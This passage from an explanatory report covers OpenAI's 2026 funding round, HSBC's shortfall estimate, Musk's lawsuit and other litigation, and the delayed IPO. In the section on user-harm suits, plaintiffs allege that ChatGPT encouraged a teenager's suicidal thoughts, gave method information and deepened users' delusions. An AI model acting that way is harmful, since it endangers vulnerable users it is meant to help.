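The smaller plan still depends on outside money. To reach $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 85 percent every year. At that rate, the company would take in roughly $580 billion over the five years, slightly less than it planned to spend on computing alone. It would also have to pay for staff, marketing and Microsoft's share of its revenue.

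### HSBC's estimate of a $207 billion shortfall

The HSBC estimate that Nolan cited in January dates from November 2025. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes its assumptions. HSBC based its cost estimate on OpenAI's new contracts with Microsoft and Amazon and its goal of 36 gigawatts of capacity, which led to the projected bill of $792 billion for cloud services and infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030.

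HSBC did not expect OpenAI to be profitable by 2030, even though it was fairly optimistic about revenue. It expected OpenAI's products to reach 44 percent of the world's adults by 2030, up from 10 percent in 2025, and a larger share of users to pay for them. It also assumed that AI companies would win part of the digital advertising market.

The published parts of the estimate do not add up to $207 billion. Techzine lists $282 billion in cumulative free cash flow, $26 billion from Nvidia's commitments and the sale of AMD shares, $24 billion in unused debt and equity facilities, and $17.5 billion in cash. These total $349.5 billion, which would leave $442.5 billion of the $792 billion computing bill unpaid. Lichtenberg, by contrast, reports that cumulative free cash flow would be negative. One possible explanation is that HSBC had already subtracted part of the computing bill to get the $282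 billion, but the press accounts do not give enough detail to confirm this.

#### What would change the estimate

HSBC calculated that raising the share of users who pay from 10 to 20 percent would add $194 billion in revenue, almost as much as the whole shortfall. Another 500 million users would add only $36 billion, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030*. The shortfall would shrink by less than these amounts because serving those customers would use some of the extra revenue.

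In March 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, which means that only about 6 percent of its users paid. Advertising was also at an early stage. OpenAI said its advertising trial had reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks, but that was less than 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue.

OpenAI could also use its computing power more efficiently or borrow more. HSBC thought borrowing might be the hardest option, because Oracle and Meta had recently taken on so much debt for AI that investors were becoming nervous.

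By the end of March, two of HSBC's assumptions were out of date. If OpenAI spent $600 billion on computing by 2030 instead of $792 billion, it would save $192 billion, nearly enough to cover the shortfall. It had also raised far more from investors than HSBC had assumed, and on paper the extra money more than covered the rest. But the two computing figures may not include the same costs, and buying less computing power could limit sales.

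### The $122 billion round

OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its funding round on February 27. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. By March 31, when OpenAI said the round had closed, a broader group had added $12 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). The group included Microsoft, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and asset managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity. More than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through banks, a first for OpenAI.

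The whole round was almost twice the roughly $64 billion that OpenAI had raised in total by January, and twice the $60 billion it had reportedly discussed raising in an IPO.

But OpenAI did not have all the money when it announced the closing.

| Investor | Amount | When it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | First quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | $35 billion | $13.7 billion in the second quarter, $21.3 billion in July |
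| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion on April 1 and July 1, with $10 billion planned for October 1 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Not published |
| All others | $12 billion | Not published |

After SoftBank's first payment on April 1, OpenAI had received at most $67 billion of the $122 billion round, leaving at least $55 billion, or 45 percent, outstanding. OpenAI accurately called the total "committed capital", but headlines about a $122 billion deal could easily give the impression that the cash had arrived. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report, which confirms the first $15 billion.

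OpenAI also expanded a credit line to about $4.7 billion, which it had not yet used. The lenders included HSBC and the two banks reportedly preparing its IPO, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

#### Amazon's condition

The round gave OpenAI a financial reason to list. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* of February 27, Amazon could invest the $35 billion whenever it wanted, but it had to invest if OpenAI either met certain milestones or listed in the United States. If neither happened and Amazon had not invested by the end of 2028, the commitment would lapse.

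Amazon kept the milestones secret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone, and some journalists guessed that it was AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", according to GeekWire. His statement does not rule out AGI as the milestone, because a deal could require a payment when AGI is reached without ending then.

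Amazon would have gained from an IPO at a higher valuation because it had the right to buy shares at the March price even after a listing. If the IPO had valued OpenAI's existing shares at $1 trillion instead of $852 billion, Amazon would have paid $35 billion for shares worth about $41 billion.

Amazon invested the full amount before OpenAI went public. It disclosed the investment on July 31 without explaining why it had paid, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had submitted its draft S-1 in June, but by GeekWire's reading of the contract, that alone did not oblige Amazon to pay, because the obligation would take effect no earlier than five business days after OpenAI published its S-1. So either OpenAI had reached the secret milestone, or Amazon chose to invest early.

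An IPO could have brought forward SoftBank's July and October payments to OpenAI, but the investment did not depend on one, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank expected to own about 13 percent of OpenAI after investing a total of $64.6 billion.

SoftBank borrowed the full $10 billion for its April payment, as it disclosed in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and did the same in July. Both loans came from a $40 billion bridge facility, which is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with other financing. This gave SoftBank its own reason to want an IPO, since listed shares are easier to sell or borrow against.

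### Suppliers that invest in their customer

Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing power to OpenAI, provided $80 billion of the round, or about two-thirds. Critics call such deals circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company and the company spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and the AI company reports a successful funding round. Both look healthier, although neither has received money from an outside customer.

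Alongside Amazon's investment, OpenAI agreed the same day to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips. The two companies also linked the investment to a joint product agreement. GeekWire found that if that agreement had ended before Amazon paid the $35 billion, the commitment to pay it would have ended too.

One critic, the DA Davidson analyst Gil Luria, had told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". If he was right, OpenAI's suppliers were counting on sales that might never happen.

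The second concern was the debt OpenAI's partners had taken on. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) reported that Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds to build infrastructure for OpenAI, and that SoftBank had raised about $20 billion that year for its AI investments. If OpenAI could not pay its suppliers, their lenders could also lose money.

The suppliers replied that demand for AI is real and that financing is the bottleneck. Nvidia (2026) argued in its August quarterly report that AI developers need much more computing power but cannot yet borrow on the terms available to financially stronger companies. Nvidia also disclosed in the report that it had guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's planned data centers in Ohio. The guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI argues that more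 computing power leads to better models, which bring in more revenue to pay for the next data centers.

Nvidia's reply explains why it helps OpenAI, but OpenAI is also a risky tenant if it needs a supplier to guarantee its rent. The claim that circular deals inflate Nvidia's sales is weaker. Nvidia took in $178 billion in the six months to July 26, 2026. Even if OpenAI had spent the entire $30 billion on Nvidia's chips in that period, that would be only 17 percent of Nvidia's sales.

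The criticism is stronger when applied to OpenAI's valuation. A supplier may accept a high price for OpenAI's shares because it also profits from OpenAI's orders. Most buyers in an IPO would have nothing to sell to OpenAI, so the $852 billion valuation is weak evidence of what they would pay.

### The missed targets

The Journal's April 27 story about Friar's doubts, published four weeks after the round closed, also reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year and had lost ground to Anthropic among programmers and business customers. ChatGPT had failed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and too many subscribers were canceling, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

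Friar feared that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough, according to the Journal's text, which Low reproduced. Friar and Altman's denial, published in The Standard, included no sales figures.

The user target was easier to check. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI gave a similar number in March. ChatGPT approached the target of one billion only in late July, about seven months after the deadline.

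The missed revenue targets are harder to judge because, as Munster pointed out, the Journal did not make clear whether they were OpenAI's ordinary forecasts or more ambitious "stretch" targets, or by how much the company had missed them. He thought OpenAI's revenue was probably doubling every year.

OpenAI's first-quarter revenue of nearly $6 billion, almost half its total for 2025, supports Munster's view that growth was still strong. To reach its $30 billion target for 2026, OpenAI needed another $24 billion in the remaining three quarters, which it would take in if revenue grew by 15 percent each quarter. Monthly revenue had risen by up to 20 percent between the end of 2025 and March, from at least $1.67 billion to about $2 billion.

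So OpenAI could miss some of its monthly targets and still meet the annual one. Friar's concern was still reasonable, because OpenAI had signed contracts for computing power years before it would earn the money to pay for it. If revenue grew by 60 percent a year from 2025 instead of 85 percent, it would reach about $137 billion in 2030, less than half of OpenAI's forecast.

### Whether the money made a listing less urgent

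At the end of 2025, OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. It expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, so without new funding it would have had almost no cash left by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore needed a lot of money soon, from private or public investors, when the Journal reported its plan for a fourth-quarter IPO.

The March round largely solved that problem. Together with its existing cash, the round gave OpenAI almost $147 billion once all the investors had paid, or about $120 billion after the expected burn in 2026. If revenue doubled to $60 billion in 2027 and OpenAI still burned 83 percent of it, the company would use $50 billion and start 2028 with about $70 billion. That was slightly less than the operating loss it had once forecast for 2028, so it would probably need to raise more money by then.

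heise online had taken Altman's December remark about "shareholder limits" to mean that private funding was running out. The March round showed that it was not, at least for the moment. Individuals could now invest through their banks, and OpenAI said that several exchange-traded funds run by the asset manager ARK Invest would also hold its shares. These had been two of the attractions of an IPO.

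But the round also raised the price that an IPO had to reach. SoftBank holds preferred shares, whose owners usually get their money back first if a company is sold cheaply. These shares turn into ordinary ones in an IPO, so SoftBank would normally lose that protection just as the market set a new price.

The $1 trillion valuation in press reports was 17 percent above the March valuation of $852 billion. At the same multiple of revenue, roughly 35, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion once its annualized revenue rose from about $24 billion to $28 billion, which would take less than three months at the pace of early 2026. But at a multiple of 25, it would need $34 billion in annualized revenue to be worth even $852 billion.

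OpenAI had enough cash to wait for a better price. In June, Altman reportedly called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Until July, OpenAI still had a reason to list in 2026, because an IPO would secure $35 billion from Amazon. That reason disappeared once Amazon had paid.

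## The lawsuits that could have stopped a listing

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most serious legal threat to a 2026 IPO, because he wanted a court to undo the restructuring that had given OpenAI ordinary shares to sell. In May a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims a few weeks before OpenAI submitted its draft S-1. OpenAI's other cases are more likely to cost it money than to stop a listing, although in November four nonprofits asked a court to halt its work on new models.

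### How a lawsuit affects an IPO

A lawsuit can block an IPO if it could change who owns or controls the company. Every S-1 needs a lawyer's opinion that the new shares will be legally valid, and a lawyer will find it hard to give that opinion while a judge is deciding whether to cancel the transaction that created the shares.

Other suits only lower the price. Suppose investors think a company is worth $1 trillion if it wins a case and $600 billion if it loses, and they see a 10 percent chance of a loss. They should value it at no more than $960 billion, and they may offer less because they dislike the uncertainty.

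The S-1 must describe each material lawsuit, including the court, the parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. A company can generally leave out a claim for damages if the sum is no more than 10 percent of its current assets, which are its cash and anything it expects to turn into cash within a year. OpenAI had roughly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025, so its threshold was at least about $2.5 billion. But a company must add together claims that raise largely the same issues, and the exemption does not cover suits that mainly seek a court order.

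Under accounting rules, a company must deduct a loss from a lawsuit from its reported profit once the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If it expects to lose between $2 billion and $5 billion and no figure in that range is more likely than another, it records $2 billion and discloses that it could lose $3 billion more. If a loss is possible but not probable, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts without recording it.

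Lawsuits also make internal documents public, and evidence from one case can help plaintiffs in another. Musk's suit revealed parts of a personal journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI in New York over copyright then demanded the journal. OpenAI called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy" in February 2026, according to the legal news service Law360.

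### What Musk claimed and what he wanted

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then sued again in federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking donations for a charity and turning it into a business that enriched them. His *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025) called OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon".

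In November 2024, Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop an early version of the restructuring while the case continued. She refused, calling such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted", according to *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. But she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money only for a stated charitable purpose. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial.

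#### The sum demanded

That month Musk demanded between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion from OpenAI, and between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion from Microsoft. Many press reports gave the sum of the two upper figures, about $134 billion, while some gave $150 billion. The upper figure for OpenAI was roughly 2,900 times what Musk had donated.

Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions.

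The nonprofit would have owed this money to Musk personally, and nearly all its wealth was in OpenAI shares. At the October 2025 valuation, $109 billion was 84 percent of its stake, or about 22 percent of OpenAI. If the nonprofit had paid in shares, Musk could have been a very large shareholder in OpenAI at the time of the IPO while also running a competitor, xAI.

#### The change of plan in April

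Three weeks before the trial, Musk gave up any claim to money for himself. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he asked for five court orders instead.

| What Musk asked for | What it could have meant for a listing |
|---|---|
| Undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company | OpenAI might have had no ordinary shares to sell |
| Remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman as company officers | OpenAI would have needed new leaders to present the IPO to investors |
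| Make Altman and Brockman hand their equity and other gains to the charity | Brockman's stake would have gone to the Foundation |
| Return all other improper gains to the charity, including Microsoft's | The Foundation could have owned more of OpenAI, and other shareholders less |
| Hold OpenAI permanently to its founding promises on safety and open research | The court could have reviewed future share sales, possibly including the IPO |

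The new plan was worse for a listing than the old one. OpenAI might have settled a claim for money or paid it over time, but it could not sell shares to the public before it knew what kind of organization it would be.

OpenAI (2026) told the court three days later that the change was a "legal ambush". It argued that Musk was now suing on behalf of the nonprofit, which the judge had already ruled he had no right to do. It added that California law did not allow a former director and donor to seek the removal of a charity's directors.

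OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not tried to stop the October 2025 restructuring, although he knew the terms a month beforehand. Musk's nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about "earlier" restructurings rather than that one. OpenAI warned that undoing the restructuring would disrupt many parties who had relied on it. This was a strong argument by April, because investors had just committed $122 billion to the restructured company.

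On April 24, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims. Only two of his original 26 claims went to trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that the jury's verdict would be only advisory. The judge would make the final decision and, if Musk won, hear separate arguments about remedies.

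### The trial in Oakland

Jury selection began on April 27, and lawyers gave closing arguments on May 14. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said OpenAI had broken the charitable trust by becoming a profit-driven business. He argued that the $13 billion Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2023 helped Altman and Brockman enrich themselves while OpenAI neglected safety and kept its technology closed.

OpenAI could reply that its nonprofit had become extremely rich. Molo compared that defense to that of a bank robber who points to the money he left in the vault. He also said the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and worked mainly on grants, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

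OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said there was no evidence that Musk had placed conditions on his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had promised to keep the business a nonprofit. She also said Musk had taken part in many discussions about creating a for-profit subsidiary before he left.

In those talks, the founders considered giving Musk a majority interest in the subsidiary. He would have appointed four of the 12 board members, while Altman, Brockman and co-founder Ilya Sutskever would have had one seat each, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk quickly as other investors joined.

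OpenAI said that Musk was really trying to help xAI, which he had founded in 2023. He had also bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, an offer OpenAI rejected. These facts do not settle whether OpenAI owed a duty to its donors. But the 2017 talks weakened Musk's case, because he had been willing to make OpenAI a for-profit business when he expected to control it.

#### What the testimony revealed about ownership

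Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and that he had not invested any of his own money, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At the March valuation of $852 billion, that is about 3.5 percent of the company. The size of his stake had not been public before.

Brockman also disclosed financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of Altman's family office, then worth $10 million, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Brockman owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras at times when OpenAI was discussing buying it. OpenAI has since said it will spend heavily on Cerebras chips. He also has a stake in Helion, a fusion company in which Altman is a major investor. Altman left Helion's board in March because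 Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together.

OpenAI would have had to publish much of this in its S-1 anyway, where it could have explained how it manages these conflicts of interest. Instead, the public first heard about them in court, when Musk's lawyer raised them in questioning to suggest that Brockman was not independent of Altman.

The trial also revived doubts about Altman's honesty. Former technology chief Mira Murati said in video testimony that he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Investors have reason to care, because Altman would have to certify a listed OpenAI's accounts.

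### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. They found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk had testified that he concluded only in late 2022 that his co-founders were betraying their promise, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. If the jurors had counted the three years from that date, his 2024 suit would have been on time.

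The jury had to answer only two of the eight questions on its form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). It never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The status of that appeal is unclear.

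Musk would probably find it hard to win an appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans. The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if he won, the court would probably order another trial rather than immediately undo the restructuring.

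If Musk had won in May, the plan for a fourth-quarter IPO would very probably have ended. The judge would still have had to choose remedies, and OpenAI would almost certainly have appealed. Until the appeal was over, investors could not have been sure who would own or run the company.

Most legal analysts had expected Musk to lose, as Goldman noted, so OpenAI had good reason to keep preparing during the trial. It was reportedly working on its draft prospectus two days after the verdict.

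### Other suits by Musk's companies

xAI accused OpenAI of using a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal its trade secrets. US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on June 15, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If it revived the case and won, OpenAI might have to pay damages or stop using particular information, but the suit does not challenge its ownership.

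In August 2025, xAI and Musk's social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that the two companies had harmed competition by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. A judge refused to dismiss the case that autumn. A ruling against OpenAI could force it to pay damages and give up its special place on Apple's phones. An S-1 would have to explain this risk if many users reach ChatGPT through the iPhone.

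### Copyright claims

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. Courts later combined its case with similar lawsuits by other newspapers and authors. OpenAI argues that training is "fair use", an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In February 2026, the two sides were still fighting over evidence, including Brockman's journal.

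A court can award up to $150,000 in damages for each work that a company deliberately infringed. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over about 500,000 pirated books, or roughly $3,000 per book. At the legal maximum, damages for the same number of books would be $75 billion.

A settlement is the better guide to what OpenAI might pay. One the size of Anthropic's would equal little more than 1 percent of OpenAI's March funding round, and even one several times larger would not prevent an IPO. A ruling that training requires permission would be a greater danger, because OpenAI would then have to pay for licenses or leave the material out of future models. The *Times* also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its work. Such an order could stop a listing, but courts have less disruptive ways to compensate publishers.

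OpenAI has won a different case over training data, in which anonymous programmers accused it and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub, a site where developers share software. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the programmers had not made it clear enough that they were challenging the use of code as an input to AI, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Because the court ruled on how the programmers had presented their case, the decision gives OpenAI little protection against better-prepared plaintiffs.

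### Claims that ChatGPT harmed its users

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. In November 2025, other families and users filed seven more suits in California, four of them over suicides. Some plaintiffs said ChatGPT had deepened their delusions.

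OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed the product to keep people talking and released it without enough testing. They must prove that the design was defective and that it caused the harm, which is difficult when a user was already ill.

One such case would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. But ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so claims could multiply quickly if plaintiffs started winning. A thousand claims at $10 million each would total $10 billion, which would matter to investors but not stop an IPO. A court could also require stronger safeguards, which might lead people to use ChatGPT less.

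The timing of a verdict could matter more than the amount. If a jury awarded large damages during the road show, OpenAI would have to update its prospectus and might have to delay pricing while investors worked out what the award meant for similar claims.

### The November suit to halt new models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

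The suit names OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits say such practices include developing AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

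The nonprofits face two major obstacles. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if the conduct cost them money or property, so the groups must show that they had such a loss. They must also convince a judge that existing law restricts this kind of research, even though Congress has not regulated it.

An order granting everything the nonprofits asked for would hurt OpenAI more than any damages award, because its revenue forecasts depend on new models. But such an order is unlikely, especially early in the case. Anthropic faces the same claims and still went public a week after the nonprofits sued, so the suit alone does not prevent a listing.

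OpenAI's S-1 could give the nonprofits more evidence. Securities law requires a company to warn investors about serious risks, and the nonprofits could quote those warnings in court. If OpenAI played down the dangers instead, shareholders could sue after an accident. Playing them down is also harder after OpenAI's July security failure at Hugging Face, because investors will expect the S-1 to discuss it in detail.

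### From the June filing to December

By the time OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 in June, a court was no longer likely to undo the restructuring or remove Altman. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit came almost four months before OpenAI would have had to publish its S-1 for even the earliest fourth-quarter debut, so the lawsuit probably does not explain the missed date.

As of December 2026, Musk's planned appeal is a small risk with potentially severe consequences. Copyright and user-harm claims are more likely to cost OpenAI money, but they would mainly affect its share price. The November suit is the most likely to disrupt a listing in the first half of 2027, if a judge takes its request for a freeze seriously while OpenAI is trying to sell shares.

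## The confidential filing and the first talk of delay, May to July 2026

In late May 2026, several news organizations reported that OpenAI could list as early as September. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had submitted its draft S-1. By June 25 it was reportedly leaning toward waiting until 2027, because Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion and its advisers doubted that investors would pay that much in 2026.

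### The September target

On May 20, two days after the verdict in Musk's lawsuit, the Journal reported that OpenAI might submit its draft that Friday and go public as early as September, slightly earlier than the fourth-quarter date the Journal had reported in January. Altman hoped the company would be ready by September, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Quartz (2026).

The *Financial Times* gave the same dates. Bloomberg's source was a little more cautious, expecting a listing "sometime in the fall" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks*, 2026). The reports named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the lead banks. OpenAI had also hired the law firm Cooley, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI preparing imminent IPO filing eyeing September debut with GS, MS leading*.

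OpenAI confirmed none of this. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company regularly evaluates "a range of strategic options".

In May, the research firm PitchBook already considered even a fourth-quarter listing unachievable and mid-to-late 2027 more realistic, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Pressure as Its IPO Timeline Slips Further* (2026). PitchBook thought investors would want several more quarters of steady results before judging whether OpenAI's huge infrastructure deals would ever generate cash.

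### Anthropic and OpenAI submit their drafts

Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It had raised money in May at a $965 billion valuation, above OpenAI's $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Altman responded that OpenAI's priority was to build the best technology and business rather than rush to list, as Bhowmik (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Will Go Public When It Makes Sense*.

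OpenAI followed a week later with a statement of four sentences and a legal notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it had "recently" submitted the draft, so the submission could have been some days before June 8. It said it was announcing the submission because it expected the news to leak, which was reasonable after almost three weeks of press reports.

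OpenAI also wrote that it had not decided when to list. It said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans, which it did not specify, were "likely easier as a private company", but that submitting the draft gave it the option to list sooner.

The legal notice cites Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering without breaking the rules against promoting it too early, known as gun jumping. Such a notice may contain only basic facts and can't name the underwriters, which helps explain why the banks' names still came from unnamed people. They told Bloomberg that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working toward a listing as soon as the fall (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*).

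The option was valuable because the SEC's review takes up most of the time between a first draft and an IPO. On Gibson Dunn's timetable, a company prices its shares about 11 to 17 weeks after submitting the draft, but one that has finished the review needs only about three weeks to reach pricing. If OpenAI submitted its draft on June 8, it could have priced between late August and early October. It could also have finished the review and then waited, as long as it kept updating the draft with new accounts.

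#### Altman's message to staff

On the same day, Altman told employees in a Slack message that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026), which cited The Information. He wrote that many things could make it happen sooner or later within that period. The period ran to June 2027, so it included both the September target and the first half of 2027, which had been OpenAI's target in December.

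Altman gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create better AI systems, as a reason for delay unrelated to the stock market. If it began, he said, the world might change in surprising ways and OpenAI might be better off private. The faster this seemed likely to happen, the stronger the case for waiting, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment on Altman's message to staff.

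The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* questioned this explanation and pointed to financial reasons for waiting. Anthropic was growing faster and OpenAI was still burning cash, so an early listing might have led to a disappointing valuation.

Altman probably did not invent the argument for the occasion. He had given a similar reason for staying private in 2023, and Semafor reported that on June 8 he also called for an international body that could slow the development of advanced AI "when needed". A company that might slow down voluntarily would struggle to forecast its revenue growth for investors. But the argument does not explain why OpenAI had been aiming for September less than three weeks earlier.

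#### The sale of staff shares

OpenAI was also working toward a tender offer, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*. In a tender offer, buyers offer a set price for existing shares, and the money goes to the sellers rather than the company. Employees were to sell at the $852 billion valuation, Rolfes (2026) wrote in *OpenAI*, a July research note for PitchBook.

OpenAI's share price had risen about 46 percent between the October 2025 staff sale and the March funding round. If employees could sell at the March price, they had much less reason to press for an IPO.

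Others thought OpenAI could not put off a listing for long. The Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called it a "precarious moment" for the company, which seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. But he saw few other places where it could raise the enormous sums it needed, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Friar had told the Associated Press in April that public markets were "much bigger than the private markets".

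### SpaceX's listing

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, SpaceX began trading. It had merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, and was pitching itself to investors as a space company focused on AI. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led its offering too, according to the Miami Herald, so OpenAI's bankers could closely watch how investors behaved.

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, more than twice the previous record, which Saudi Aramco set in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). Some later reports put the total above $85 billion because the underwriters had an option to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price, for about $11 billion.

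The shares rose 19 percent on June 12, valuing SpaceX at more than $2 trillion, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Small investors had received about 20 percent of the shares on offer, far more than in a typical IPO, according to The Nightly's *Shares in Elon Musk’s SpaceX gain almost 20 per cent*. The price kept climbing for a few days, and by June 19 SpaceX had been worth more than Amazon, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, but the price then fell.

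The table uses the opening price from The Nightly and later prices from Rolfes.

| SpaceX's shares in June 2026 | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, June 11 | $135.00 | |
| First trade, June 12 | $150.00 | +11% |
| First close, June 12 | $160.95 | +19% |
| Highest price during trading | $225.64 | +67% |
| Highest close | $201.80 | +49% |
| Lowest price during trading, June 23 | $147.11 | +9% |
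| Close on June 25 | About $153 | +13% |

Whether this was a bad precedent depends on when an investor bought. Investors who got shares in the IPO were still up 13 percent on June 25, while those who bought at the highest close had lost 24 percent in about a week. The fall in the share price did not reduce the record sum SpaceX had raised.

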